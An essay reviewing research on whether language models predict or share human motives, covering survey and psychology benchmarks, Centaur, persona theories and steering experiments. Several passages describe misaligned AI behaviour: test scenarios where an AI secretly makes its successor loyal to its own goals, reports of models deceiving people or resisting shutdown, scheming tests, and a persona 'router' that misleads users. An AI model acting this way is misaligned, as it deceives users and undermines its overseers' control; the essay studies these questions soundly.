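A model's answers can have exactly the right mean and match nobody's, as with the predicted donation of 50 when everyone gives 0 or 100. Studies that compare averages, as Atari and colleagues did for each nation, can't detect this. Santurkar and colleagues compared whole distributions and found that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, such as approval of Joe Biden. On contentious topics, its answers came close to the most common view among liberals and moderates but didn't reflect the many who disagreed with that view. In the previous section's terms, this post-trained model behaved like a typical person from a particular group.

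The largest comparison of this kind is by Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*. They combined 20 datasets, with participants from more than 130 countries, covering opinions, personality tests, moral dilemmas, risky choices and more. They then tested how well 45 models could predict the distribution of people's answers. The basic form of their score is

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

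where P is the distribution of human answers, Q is the model's and U gives every answer the same probability. TVD, the total variation distance, is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose 80% of people would divert a train so that it kills two people instead of five. Guessing 50% is then off by 0.3. A model that predicts 70% is off by 0.1 and scores 67. A model that predicts 100% has the right majority but scores only 33, because it is off by 0.2.

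The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and the best base model scored 15.9. Ten models scored below zero, which is worse than giving every answer equal probability. Scores rose with model size, so the much stronger models of 2026 would probably do better.

Hu and colleagues measured the two kinds of model differently, so this doesn't show that post-training makes models more human. For base models, they used the probabilities of the possible answers. They asked post-trained models to state what percentage of people would choose each answer, because this gave much better results for those models. The base models' scores therefore reflect how they answer, while the post-trained models' scores reflect how well they can describe people.

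Even with this advantage, post-trained models did better only where people largely agreed. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions and sorted the questions by how divided people were. On questions with near-consensus, post-training added as much as 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew (correlation −0.94) and became a loss on the most divisive questions. For a yes-or-no question, the switch from benefit to loss would be at roughly a 76–24 split.

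*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) compares the survey answers a model gives with its descriptions of how people's answers are distributed. When a researcher asks a post-trained model the same survey question many times in the same persona, the model gives essentially the same answer each time. In every model family that Jang and colleagues could compare, the post-trained model's answers varied less than its base model's, and each further stage of post-training widened the gap. Yet asking the model once to describe the whole distribution gave less than half the error of collecting answers persona by persona. The model still had the information about how people differ, even though its own answers no longer reflected it.

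This also helps explain an apparent exception. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models have learned how characteristics are distributed in real populations, and found that post-trained models did as well as base models or better, though all did poorly. A model can have learned such facts about a population and still answer like a single member of it.

In the *SimBench* tests, even the best models matched people's stated opinions better than their choices in gambles and moral dilemmas, and motives have more to do with choices than with opinions. On a test of Machiavellianism, the willingness to manipulate others for personal gain, the best models often did worse than the uniform guess. Hu and colleagues connect this with post-training that discourages objectionable views, which seems plausible since their best models were all post-trained. If so, a chatbot that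 describes people as less manipulative than they are is poor evidence of what its base model learned.

### Predicting what people choose

Psychology experiments record what people do, whereas surveys mostly record what they say about themselves. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) collects hundreds of these experiments in a dataset called Psych-201, which contains about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants, written out as text. In one experiment, people see letter strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and press a key to indicate whether each is a real English word. The model reads the instructions and what the participant has done so far, then predicts the next key press. Its score is the log loss on people's actual responses.

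Binz and colleagues tested the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families of open models. In almost every direct comparison, the base model predicted people better than its post-trained version. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for those trained to reason step by step, and 0.07 for those trained to handle images. These effects are small (psychologists conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small), but they are consistent and have been growing. For models trained to follow instructions, the gap rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Base models meanwhile got better at predicting people from one generation to the next.

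Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation for why post-trained models match people less well than base models do, although Jang and colleagues found that post-trained models keep giving the same answer. If they were only overconfident, their top choice would still agree with what people did at least as often as the base model's, and Binz and colleagues found that it agreed less often. The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's mental shortcuts and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then removes them. An assistant that no longer makes a common human mistake is less human-like by this measure, though probably no worse as an assistant.

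They also gave the models each participant's age, gender, nationality, education and any clinical diagnosis or questionnaire results, which changed accuracy by at most 0.02 standard deviations in either direction. Models may still be able to adapt to individuals. By the middle of an experiment, a participant's earlier choices may be more informative than their age or nationality, as one would expect if models infer what a person is like mainly from behaviour.

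Base models predict human behaviour somewhat better than the assistants built from them. This supports part of the claim that models are human-like by default and that assistant training makes them less so. But accurately predicting thousands of different people is not evidence that the model contains an averaged person, because a mixture of different people predicts individuals better than an average does.

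### Centaur, a model tuned on human choices

Centaur appears to be the strongest case of a language model that behaves like people. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) made it by training Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on the predecessor of Psych-201, which contained more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. They left the original model's parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the total. They computed the loss only on the participants' responses.

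On participants whose data it had not seen, Centaur assigned people's actual choices an average probability of about 64% (a geometric mean, equivalent to a log loss of 0.44). The original Llama assigned them about 56% (log loss 0.58), and psychologists' own mathematical models, each designed for a particular kind of task, about 57% (0.56). Centaur also did better than Llama when the experimenters changed the story around a task, added an option, or introduced logic puzzles unlike anything in its training.

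Llama's 56% is the relevant figure for what pretraining produces by default. Without any special training on experiments, the model did almost as well as theories that psychologists had built for the purpose. That is impressive, though random guessing would score 50% on a task with two options. Centaur's further improvement came from training on millions of human choices, which Binz and colleagues supplied after pretraining. It shows that a pretrained model can learn to predict people well with little adjustment, but not that models are already like people before the adjustment.

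Centaur also reproduced some of the variation among people. In the two-step task, a standard experiment, some participants repeat whatever was rewarded last time, some work out the task's structure and plan accordingly, and others do a bit of both. When Binz and colleagues let Centaur play through the task by itself, its simulated participants included all three types, whereas an averaged participant would have done a bit of both every time. This result, too, comes from a model tuned on data from such people.

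Researchers disagree about how humanlike Centaur's own behaviour is. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, distinguish predicting the next choice in a real person's record from generating a whole record from scratch. They illustrate the difference with a game in which one of two options pays off 80% of the time for the first 50 rounds, after which the odds reverse. A trivial model that predicts "same choice as last time" will be right in most rounds, because people seldom change their choice. When the model plays by itself, it tends to keep choosing the initially better option long after the odds have reversed.

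Centaur had some of the same problems. It predicted choices in this game better than Llama did, but when it played by itself it adapted to the switch less well, and in some runs not at all. The comparison was with choices generated by a simple learning formula, not with human players. Namazova and colleagues then used human data from a different task, in which people explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn. Centaur didn't reproduce this effect. Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur on this task, but they reported human-like exploration.

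Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur was exploiting patterns in the sequences of choices. They took four tasks on which it did especially well and either deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to always choose the option labelled J. Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the psychologists' models did on all four tasks. When given only the earlier choices, it did better on two of them. Each change lowered its accuracy on all four tasks, so it was using the instructions to some extent. But much of its success seems to come from regularities such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their choices, which a model can exploit without any information about what people were trying to do.

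*Not Even Wrong* (2025) goes further and describes Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. It argues that the same method would work on almost any data with statistical regularities, human or not. This is a fair objection to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind, and also to the argument that a model which predicts people well must have motives like theirs. A model can predict a person's choices well from patterns that have little to do with why the person made them.

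On new tasks in Psych-201, Centaur predicted people 0.28 standard deviations better than its untuned base model. On the *SimBench* questions it scored 8.5, better than the base model but about half the 16.6 that the same base model scored with ordinary instruction training. Centaur did relatively well on questions where people disagreed, while the instruction-trained version did relatively well where they agreed.

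### Changing the text about AI

The studies described so far compare finished models with people. Tice and colleagues instead changed the pretraining text. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. One model had ordinary web text. For another, they replaced most text about AI with other documents from the same collection. The remaining two had ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, such as news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction, in which AIs faced high-stakes decisions. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

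The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the AI is designing its successor. It can give the successor the goals its developers specified, or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, and the researchers held back the other 1,503 to see whether the effects would generalise. The base models chose the bad action at these rates:

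| Text about AI in pretraining | Scenarios with matching documents | Held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Since there are only two actions, random choice would pick the bad one half the time. The 45% for ordinary web text is therefore close to chance and doesn't show a preference for the bad action. It still fits poorly with Heylighen's claim that models give ethical answers by default, at least for small models in the role of an AI. The model trained on little text about AI did better, perhaps because it defaulted to how people in general behave. That fits the idea that text about people leans mildly towards decency and that text about AI weakens this tendency.

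The last row is hard to reconcile with a single averaged character. If the model had one set of motives averaged over everything it read, 1% of extra text should have made little difference, but the rate of bad choices fell by more than thirty percentage points. A mixture explains this easily, because the words "you are an AI assistant" make text about AIs much more relevant than the billions of words about everyone else. But the effect is probably narrower than a change of character. The invented documents included about 2,800 for each matching scenario, and even the held-back scenarios came from the same field and had the same two-option format. Tice and colleagues also found that the extra documents didn't protect models from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a model misbehave much more widely.

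Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, which included about 176,000 safety examples. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad action in 34% of the matching scenarios, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also did better than the ordinary one. They suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has seen plenty of it. The models were small and each was pretrained only once, and the post-training was much simpler than what leading companies use, so the effect sizes may not carry over.

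The timing of the text also mattered. When Tice and colleagues added the good documents only in the last 1% of base training, using about a tenth as many, the post-trained model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were spread throughout training. Before post-training, the late documents had the larger effect. Word counts therefore wouldn't fully measure a writer's influence on a model, even if developers published all their training data.

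## Predicting people without being like them

A predictor is faithful to the extent that its output matches what people would produce, but it can also be alien, to the extent that its output has different causes from theirs. Whether that matters depends on which causes one means.

### The level at which a predictor is alien

Every language model is alien at the lowest level, because it multiplies matrices on computer chips and a brain doesn't. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith warns against giving this difference much weight. Human behaviour also comes from a tangle of circuits and habits, so similar complexity inside an AI doesn't make its motives strange, even if the parts work differently from ours.

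Zack M. Davis's 2024 dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* mentions small networks that researchers trained on clock arithmetic, in which 10 + 8 is 6 because the count starts again after 12. One network learned to place the numbers around a circle and find the sum by trigonometry. Another, built slightly differently, used the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. Hardly anyone adds like this, but both networks gave the right answers, even for sums not in the training data.

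Motives determine what someone does when circumstances change. Suppose two customers each return extra change to a cashier, one because she thinks keeping it would be wrong and the other because he has noticed a camera. Nobody can tell them apart by what they do while the camera is there, but they may act differently without it.

If a predictor's output matched a decent person's in every situation, including those nobody has written about, its motives would make no practical difference, however alien they were. But pretraining rewards a match only on the text it contains, so alien motives could matter in situations outside that text.

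A language model can produce strange output without having strange motives. Models have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and miscounted the letters in "strawberry", which few educated adults would do. Marks and colleagues compare this to a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may want the character to be wrong, may not know the right temperature, or may be using the number to send readers a coded message. Only in the last case is the author doing something other than portraying the character. For most of the odd mistakes that models make, ignorance is a more likely explanation than a hidden motive.

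### Yudkowsky's argument, step by step

Yudkowsky's 2023 post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* is about how models think, and it doesn't discuss motives separately. Its argument goes roughly like this:

1. Predicting a particular piece of text can take more ability than writing it.
2. A predictor of someone's mistakes need not be prone to them, and can play a person without sharing that person's nature.
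3. The task of predicting text is therefore different from the task of being a human, and harder.
4. So it would be surprising if a system trained on that task ended up thinking the way humans do.

To show that prediction can be harder than writing, Yudkowsky imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Whoever wrote "8,633, 89, 97" only had to multiply 89 by 97, but the predictor is given 8,633 first and has to find the factors. If it can predict only that a two-digit prime comes next, it spreads its probability evenly over 21 candidates and its log loss is about 3.0. If it can factor the number, only 89 and 97 remain and the loss falls to 0.69. Yudkowsky argues that training therefore goes on rewarding improvement long after the predictor has surpassed the writer, though he doesn't expect a language model to factor really large numbers.

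Yudkowsky and Soares give a more practical example in *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, on their book's companion site. A model has to predict the next words of a doctor's report, which describes a patient with confusion and tremors and then states that the ammonia levels in the blood "were found to be". The doctor only had to copy the lab result, but the model has to guess it from what it has learned about medicine. Training adjusts the model slightly after each guess, and they write that after enough reports it makes certain diagnoses better than most doctors.

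If an actress knows you well enough to guess which errors you will make, she can make them on cue when she plays you, even if she is less error-prone than you are.

Yudkowsky's most extreme example is a person who, when asked for random words, says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." Anyone can make up such words, but suppose a mind hears the first three, perhaps after reading everything the speaker has ever posted online, and gives "mongo" a 20% chance of coming next. It could play the speaker very well, and it would obviously be far more intelligent than the speaker. Yudkowsky guesses that most of its effort would go into working out exactly who is talking, and very little into talking like them. If he is right, a predictor shouldn't be pictured as a general ability to be any human plus a small part that decides which human to be.

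### Kulveit's reply

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that an unlimited prediction task doesn't make human-like thinking unlikely, because human brains face such a task too. He relied on predictive processing, a neuroscience theory that Astral Codex Ten also brings up, which holds that the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and learns from its errors. These predictions can be arbitrarily hard. For example, a friend of Kulveit's helped analyse the collider data that revealed the Higgs boson, and predicting what such a person will see on the screen takes a good deal of physics.

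Kulveit thinks the important differences are in what data the two systems get, how they are built and what limits they work under. A real system can't predict everything, so it has to use its limited resources where they reduce error most. Kulveit applies this to mistakes. Some are systematic, and the simplest way to predict these is often to go through the process that produced them. Others are random, and a limited system would waste effort trying to predict them.

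Suppose a schoolboy always forgets to carry when he adds, so he types 47 + 38 = 75. A model could memorise his answer to each of the 8,100 possible sums of two two-digit numbers, but learning the boy's own rule, which is to add the columns and drop the carry, would take much less capacity. If he also hits a wrong key 5% of the time, assigning a 5% probability to typing errors would take less capacity than trying to predict when each one will happen.

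The example also supports part of Yudkowsky's point. A predictor can contain human-like processes without being, as a whole, like any of the people it predicts. The model contains the boy's faulty procedure, but it also needs the correct one to predict his teacher. If jealousy works in a regular way, the most efficient way to predict a jealous character may be to run something that works like jealousy. It would then be the character's jealousy, just as the missing carry is the boy's mistake.

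Kulveit also objects to arguing from what a loss function would "like" a system to do. People have an incentive to predict winning lottery numbers, but we can infer almost nothing from that about how they think. The example of a mind that foresees "mongo" is a poor guide for the same reason. It replaces something moderately hard to understand with something close to a god, since a limited system would learn to recognise a list of random words and give up on predicting them closely.

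Yudkowsky answered that he had been responding to the argument that a system trained to imitate human text can never become smarter than the people who wrote it. He meant "harder than being an actual human" in the sense that being as capable as a human is not enough to do the task. He agreed that text prediction isn't harder in principle than the tasks humans evolved for, leaving aside human levels of performance, and said he hadn't meant that it was. Kulveit accepted that human ability doesn't limit what such a system can do, but still thought parts of the post's argument were invalid.

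Both agree that prediction can demand more than human ability, and the actress example still illustrates what is possible. But the task being harder doesn't imply that the predictor is probably not human-like inside. As another commenter pointed out, whether to expect different thinking should depend on whether the task is different, and hardly at all on how difficult it is. The task is clearly different, which is some reason to expect different thinking, but Kulveit has given a reason to expect similar thinking wherever copying the human process takes little computation. Experiments on the insides of models can partly show how often that happens.

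Kulveit doesn't claim that models think like people. Kulveit says that limits can push either way, and that GPT-4 has a breadth no human has because it models the writing of all humanity. Kulveit compares this to Amazon's recommendation system, which serves a hundred million customers better than any one person could, though a person who studied a single customer closely would probably serve that customer better. A system with such a broad job may well find methods that no person would need.

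Translation might be a case of this. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* describes a hypothetical model that has read human text and alien text but no translations between the two. The linguist Daniel Everett has demonstrated how a person can learn a language they have never heard before by working with someone who speaks it. The model would have only the two sets of text, so if it could translate between them, it would have to learn in some other way, such as by matching patterns across them.

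### What the comparison with brains leaves out

Even if brains and language models are both predictors, people also want things, and it is unclear what in a text predictor would correspond to wanting. Kulveit's *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, from the same year, discusses this in terms of active inference, the theory of action that goes with predictive processing. According to this theory, a creature can reduce its prediction errors either by changing its expectations to fit the world or by changing the world to fit its expectations. Some human expectations are more or less fixed and so work like wants. For example, someone who can't stop "expecting" to be warm will put on a coat.

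Pretraining includes nothing that obviously corresponds to these fixed expectations. The model changes to fit the text, which does not change. So the theory gives some support to the idea that a predictor might think like a person, but rather less to the idea that it would share people's motivations.

Kulveit's post describes a way for models to affect the text they learn from. Suppose a model produces a very good explanation of a formula. People learn it from the model and repeat it in papers and blogs, which end up in the next model's training data. Training then strengthens whatever computation produced the explanation, because it now predicts the text better. Over time, models would make the world's text more like their own predictions. Kulveit thinks it is confusing to describe this as the model wanting something, since the process doesn't require intentions or goals. That seems right,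 though the process could still have effects that nobody wanted.

### Does the actress have motives?

Critics of Yudkowsky's actress analogy have concentrated on the fact that the actress has motives of her own. In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a pessimist called Doomimir offers a version of the analogy to an optimist called Simplicia: predicting the conversation in a bar doesn't make you drunk. Simplicia asks whether the same reasoning would show that a network can predict the answers to clock arithmetic without doing clock arithmetic. Doomimir replies that arithmetic consists only of knowledge. He says a predictor of drunks needs to know what the drunks know in addition to everything else it knows, and being drunk would only get in the way. He argues that predicting nice people is likewise different from being nice.

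Simplicia has two good answers. The first is that safety requires nice behaviour, and an actress who never leaves her role is as safe as someone who is actually nice. Doomimir replies that a con man may pay back five dollars so that you will lend him more. Con men do this, but the comparison assumes a hidden plan, which is the point in dispute. The second is to ask how being nice would interfere with prediction, since kindness doesn't make people worse at nearly everything, including prediction, the way drink does.

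Kindness would make a predictor less accurate if it distorted its probabilities, and so would any other motive. Suppose that a villain in a certain kind of story does the cruel thing 90% of the time, but a kind predictor is reluctant to expect cruelty and puts the figure at 80%. Its average log loss rises from 0.325 to 0.362, or about 11%. Training would push against that, and just as hard against a predictor that distorted its probabilities out of malice or to serve some goal we couldn't understand. A motive can escape this pressure only if it doesn't affect predictions on the training text. So pretraining by itself gives us little reason to expect either a kind predictor or a scheming one.

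Doomimir argues that an alien motive could still arise because a model needs a representation of nice people to predict them, but nothing puts that representation in charge, just as your beliefs about what your boss wants don't take control of your brain. Simplicia objects that this assumes the model already contains an agent with goals that consults the representation. A language model may contain no such agent. Doomimir replies "For now", because he expects that any system doing powerful enough work will have to search for ways of reaching goals. This is a prediction about later and more capable systems, and even if it is correct, it doesn't mean that a base model has goals separate from those of the people it predicts.

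Behaviour can also go wrong without any actress. Simplicia mentions an AI that learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand edge of the level. When the designers put the coin somewhere else, the AI might still run to the right, because going right and getting the coin had been the same thing in training. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training games was enough to fix this. Doomimir thinks a language model contains thousands of such mismatches and that nobody could list them in advance. He may be right, and I think this is a better reason to worry about alien predictors than the actress is, because it doesn't require a hidden performer.

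### Do human concepts lead to human motives?

A model learns human concepts from human text long before anyone trains it to be an assistant. Carlsmith argues that this makes human-like motives more likely. By the time developers start rewarding helpful and honest answers, the model already has concepts of helpfulness and honesty, so training can attach its motives to them. Knowing what honesty is doesn't make anyone honest, as Carlsmith grants, but it is easier to build a motive around a concept the model already has.

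He contrasts this with natural selection, a comparison Yudkowsky and Soares often use. Evolution selected humans for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes that they and their relatives pass on, but hardly anyone cares about that for its own sake. Pessimists take this as a sign that a training process doesn't instil the goal it selects for. Carlsmith replies that evolution couldn't have made our ancestors care about genetic fitness directly, because humans had no concept of it until recently.

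He also has some evidence from behaviour. Fairly basic training has produced assistants that behave well even in situations somewhat unlike their training, which he thinks is hard to reconcile with their having very alien minds. He complains that pessimists count Sydney as evidence that alignment is hard but don't count the scarcity of similar cases as evidence that it is easy. He says that when models have deceived people or resisted shutdown, it has mostly been for reasons a person can understand, such as finishing a task or protecting a value they were trained to have. He had not yet seen a worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a truly strange goal, though he added that this could change fast.

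In *If AIs are trained on human data*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue by analogy that human concepts help only a little. A million monkeys at typewriters won't produce the works of Shakespeare. If you ask only for the first act of Hamlet and correct the typing errors, their chances improve astronomically but are still hopeless. Yudkowsky and Soares write that caring about the right things in exactly the right way is also a narrow target.

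The monkey analogy shows that a big improvement in the odds can be worthless if they start out bad enough. If the chance is one in 10^40, making it a trillion times better leaves one in 10^28. But if the odds of ending up with roughly human motives start at 1 to 4, tripling them raises the chance from 20% to 43%. So the disagreement is mostly about where the odds start, and the analogy depends on the assumption, made without argument, that they start as low as the monkeys'.

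In the dialogue, Simplicia gives a reason to doubt that. Almost no possible programs write fluent English, and of all the ways a network could fit its training data, far more fail on new data than succeed. If we had only counted possibilities, we would have expected language models to fail. They work because training doesn't choose among those possibilities at random. The pessimist's best reply is that fluent English has a fairly definite standard and goodness may not, so success at one needn't carry over to the other. It also matters how precise the target has to be, which depends on what we want the AI to do. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind a superintelligence that nobody can correct.

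Carlsmith's conclusion is modest. He finds it quite plausible that we would find current models' motives strange if we really understood the models, and says that some of the reasoning that models wrote out during tests for scheming gives him a creepy sense of an alien mind. His argument is mainly about which motives later training will attach to the concepts that pretraining supplies, so it only indirectly supports the idea that a predictor has human motives by default. Someone could accept his argument and still think that a base model has concepts of every human motive but no motives itself.

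### The persona selection model and its rivals

Anthropic's persona selection model explains the finished assistant by starting from the predictor. According to Marks and colleagues, pretraining teaches the model a distribution over personas, much like the mixture described earlier. Before post-training, this leaves open whether the Assistant is helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example is evidence about the Assistant's character, making personas that would answer the request that way more probable and others less so. Post-training thus narrows the distribution over Assistants, and the best way to predict what the AI will do is to ask what the Assistant would do.

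In one experiment, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. It then answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and gave the number of American states as 38, although nobody had trained it to do so. A writer who uses those bird names probably lived at about that time, so the training examples were evidence for a nineteenth-century character.

The theory allows for some untidiness. The Assistant can vary with context, and the model can drop the character altogether or play it badly. It can also learn new skills in post-training, such as the format for calling a software tool. Most importantly, Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant explains everything. They describe several views of what else there might be:

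- On the masked shoggoth view, the network itself has goals, which may be inscrutable, and it plays the Assistant only because that serves them. In an unfamiliar situation it could drop the mask.
- On the router view, post-training adds a simple mechanism for choosing between personas, and the choice can serve a goal that no persona has.
- On the actor view, there is someone behind the Assistant, but that someone is another human-like persona. A faithful actor never lets personal goals affect the part. An unfaithful one is like a Hamlet who starts arguing for higher pay for actors.
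- On the narrative view, the model is writing a story in which the Assistant appears, and the story may go somewhere bad. The Assistant might be like the chemistry teacher in *Breaking Bad*, decent at first and corrupted later, without planning any of it.
- On the operating system view, the network is a neutral simulator, and all the goals belong to the characters it runs.

The router is the least familiar of these, and Marks and colleagues give an example of how it could deceive people. Suppose a base model has learned two personas, Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know who won, so the system would mislead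 its users even though neither character lies, and auditors who looked only for a dishonest character would miss the deception.

The views differ in what they imply about motives:

| View | Motives besides the Assistant's | Are they human-like? | Is it enough to understand the Assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked shoggoth | The network's own | Probably not | No |
| Router | At most a simple drive, shaped by post-training | No | No |
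| Unfaithful actor | Those of another persona | Yes | No |
| Faithful actor | Those of another persona, set aside while acting | Yes | Yes, while it stays in character |
| Narrative | None, strictly, though the plot has a direction | Partly | No |
| Operating system | None | There are none to compare | Yes |

Philosophers have worked on views of the operating system kind, which Dung and Thormann (2026) call the roleplay hypothesis. Suppose a model says it has stage fright. On this hypothesis, it is useful to describe the output as what a nervous person would say, but the model has no genuine mental states behind it. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) similarly recommends the metaphor because ordinary psychological words, taken literally, exaggerate how similar these systems are to us. Talk of role-play lets people keep using those words while keeping the systems' "essential otherness"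 in view.

The operating system view is the usual view of a model that has only been pretrained. *On the functional self of LLMs*, a 2025 post, argues that a base model has no reason to identify with any of the people it predicts. Marks and colleagues mention the more extreme idea that even a base model is an agent using its predictions for its own ends, but they set it aside.

Their main reason for thinking that the Assistant might explain everything even after post-training is that a base model can already simulate people pursuing goals of every sort, and adapting one of them is easier than creating an assistant from scratch. Evolution similarly adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. But reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed play in chess or Go from a network that has never seen a human game, so goals don't have to come from personas. The more post-training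 developers do, the more opportunity goals of that kind have to develop.

In one experiment, the researchers compared a base model with the assistant made from it. They wrote a message in which a user offers two tasks and tosses a coin to choose between them. Heads means working out a probability with dice, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The message breaks off just before the result, and the model has to continue it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, even though it was writing the user's words, not the Assistant's. Across 50 variants of the test, the base model usually gave heads and tails about equal chances.

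So post-training seems to have given the model a preference that affects its predictions even when the Assistant isn't speaking. People who hold the shoggoth view can say the network itself has acquired the preference, while those who hold the operating system view can say the Assistant's traits have leaked into everything the model writes. Marks and colleagues don't think this or their other observations do much to decide between the views. We would expect the base model's fifty-fifty result from a predictor with no preferences of its own, but also from one that had preferences and kept them out of its predictions.

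Averaged human psychology isn't on this list. The operating system has no motives, and the shoggoth's motives needn't resemble any person's. The closest item is the actor, a human-like persona with its own goals behind every part the model plays. For the hypothesis to be true, the actor would have to exist already in the base model, and its character would have to be a blend of everyone who wrote the training text. The persona selection model doesn't rule this out, but none of the arguments for that model support it.

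## What experiments show about the process behind the predictions

Good predictions of human text don't show whether the process behind them is human-like, because an equally accurate predictor that worked very differently from a human mind would make the same ones. Researchers therefore also look at what happens inside a model as it runs, change parts of it to see how the output changes, and study cases where the output stops looking human.

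Finding human concepts inside a model doesn't establish whether it works like a human mind either. A model that worked like a cruel person would need some internal state corresponding to cruelty, but so would a model that worked nothing like a person and had to predict cruel people. It is more useful to have evidence about things that prediction doesn't require, such as a preference that stays the same whichever character the model plays.

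### Traits that researchers can turn up or down

At each stage of processing a token, a language model produces thousands of numbers called activations. A persona vector is a direction in the space of possible activations that corresponds to a character trait. To find one for evil, Runjin Chen and others (2025) had assistants answer questions as an evil character and then as a harmless one, averaged the activations over each set of answers, and subtracted the harmless average from the evil one. Adding this difference to the activations makes later answers more evil, and subtracting it makes them less so.

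Chen's team worked on post-trained models. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted the method to base models, which don't reliably follow instructions. They tested four traits (evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour) at 17 points during the pretraining of an open model, OLMo-3 7B. For evil, they described a character called Alex who means to cause harm, and had the model continue a passage about Alex finding a neighbour's wallet.

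The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. They may have existed earlier, when the model couldn't yet write coherently enough for the method to work. Vectors from early in pretraining also changed the behaviour of the finished assistant. Humour was the exception and had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The results were broadly similar in a second model, Apertus 8B, though its early vectors for evil had almost no effect on its assistant version.

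The vector had an uneven effect on the base model. Another AI scored the model's continuations of neutral prompts for evil on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores averaged 1.6 without intervention, and the vector added about 13 points, with a spread of more than 20 points between individual continuations.

Both views predict that such vectors exist, but their effects are still informative. In the dialogue between Doomimir and Simplicia, Doomimir argued that a model's representation of nice people needn't control anything. The experiments show that representations of traits do affect what a model writes. However, they change the behaviour of the character in the passage, such as making Alex crueller, and the model's own motives, if it has any, remain unknown. The result fits a mixture of characters better than an averaged person, since a model with only one blended character would not need a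 setting that runs from harmless to evil.

### Where the Assistant stands among the characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three post-trained models play 275 roles and answer the same 240 questions in each. They recorded the average activations for each role and calculated the directions along which the roles differed most. The main direction was nearly the same in all three models. Reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards and ghosts were towards the other.

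An averaged character should be near the middle in every direction. The default Assistant was at an intermediate position in most directions but almost at the end of the main one. Lu and colleagues used this to define the Assistant Axis, the direction from the average of the roles to the Assistant. The result counts against the Assistant being an average of all the characters a model can play. It is weaker evidence about an average of humanity, because the list of roles included a leviathan and a hive and was not meant to represent the human population.

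To see whether the direction existed before post-training, Lu and colleagues took it from two assistants and added it to the activations of base models. They collected 400 continuations of openings such as "My job is to" at each steering strength. With more steering towards the Assistant, the imagined speakers were more often therapists or consultants, less often people with a religious purpose, and more likely to describe themselves as friendly or kind. So the direction already corresponded to helpful kinds of people, and they think post-training added other associations, such as being an AI. This doesn't show that a base model leans towards such people without steering.

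Steering assistants away from the Assistant persona partially tests the masked shoggoth view. If the Assistant were a mask worn by one alien agent, we might expect to see the same thing every time the mask slipped. Instead, the results varied by model. Qwen tended to produce human life stories, including that of an economist born in São Paulo, while Gemma more often produced nonhuman characters and Llama produced both. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma produced mystical, poetic prose, which is strange, though people have written a great deal of it.

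Marks and colleagues describe other ways the Assistant can disappear. Asking an assistant to repeat a word many times can make it produce text resembling its pretraining data. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, the model continued the request as if it were part of a computer file. In all these cases, another character or document replaced the Assistant. We would expect this from a neutral simulator. It's weaker evidence against an agent that hides its goals, since such an agent might have no reason to reveal them in these situations.

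### The coin toss and the question of preferences

In the coin-toss test from the previous section, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a post-trained model, strongly favoured the result that meant a task it preferred, while its base model usually stayed near 50%. Marks and colleagues made the 50 versions of the test by pairing each of five preferred tasks with each of five that the assistant disliked, then swapping which task went with heads. The swap rules out a general bias towards the word "heads".

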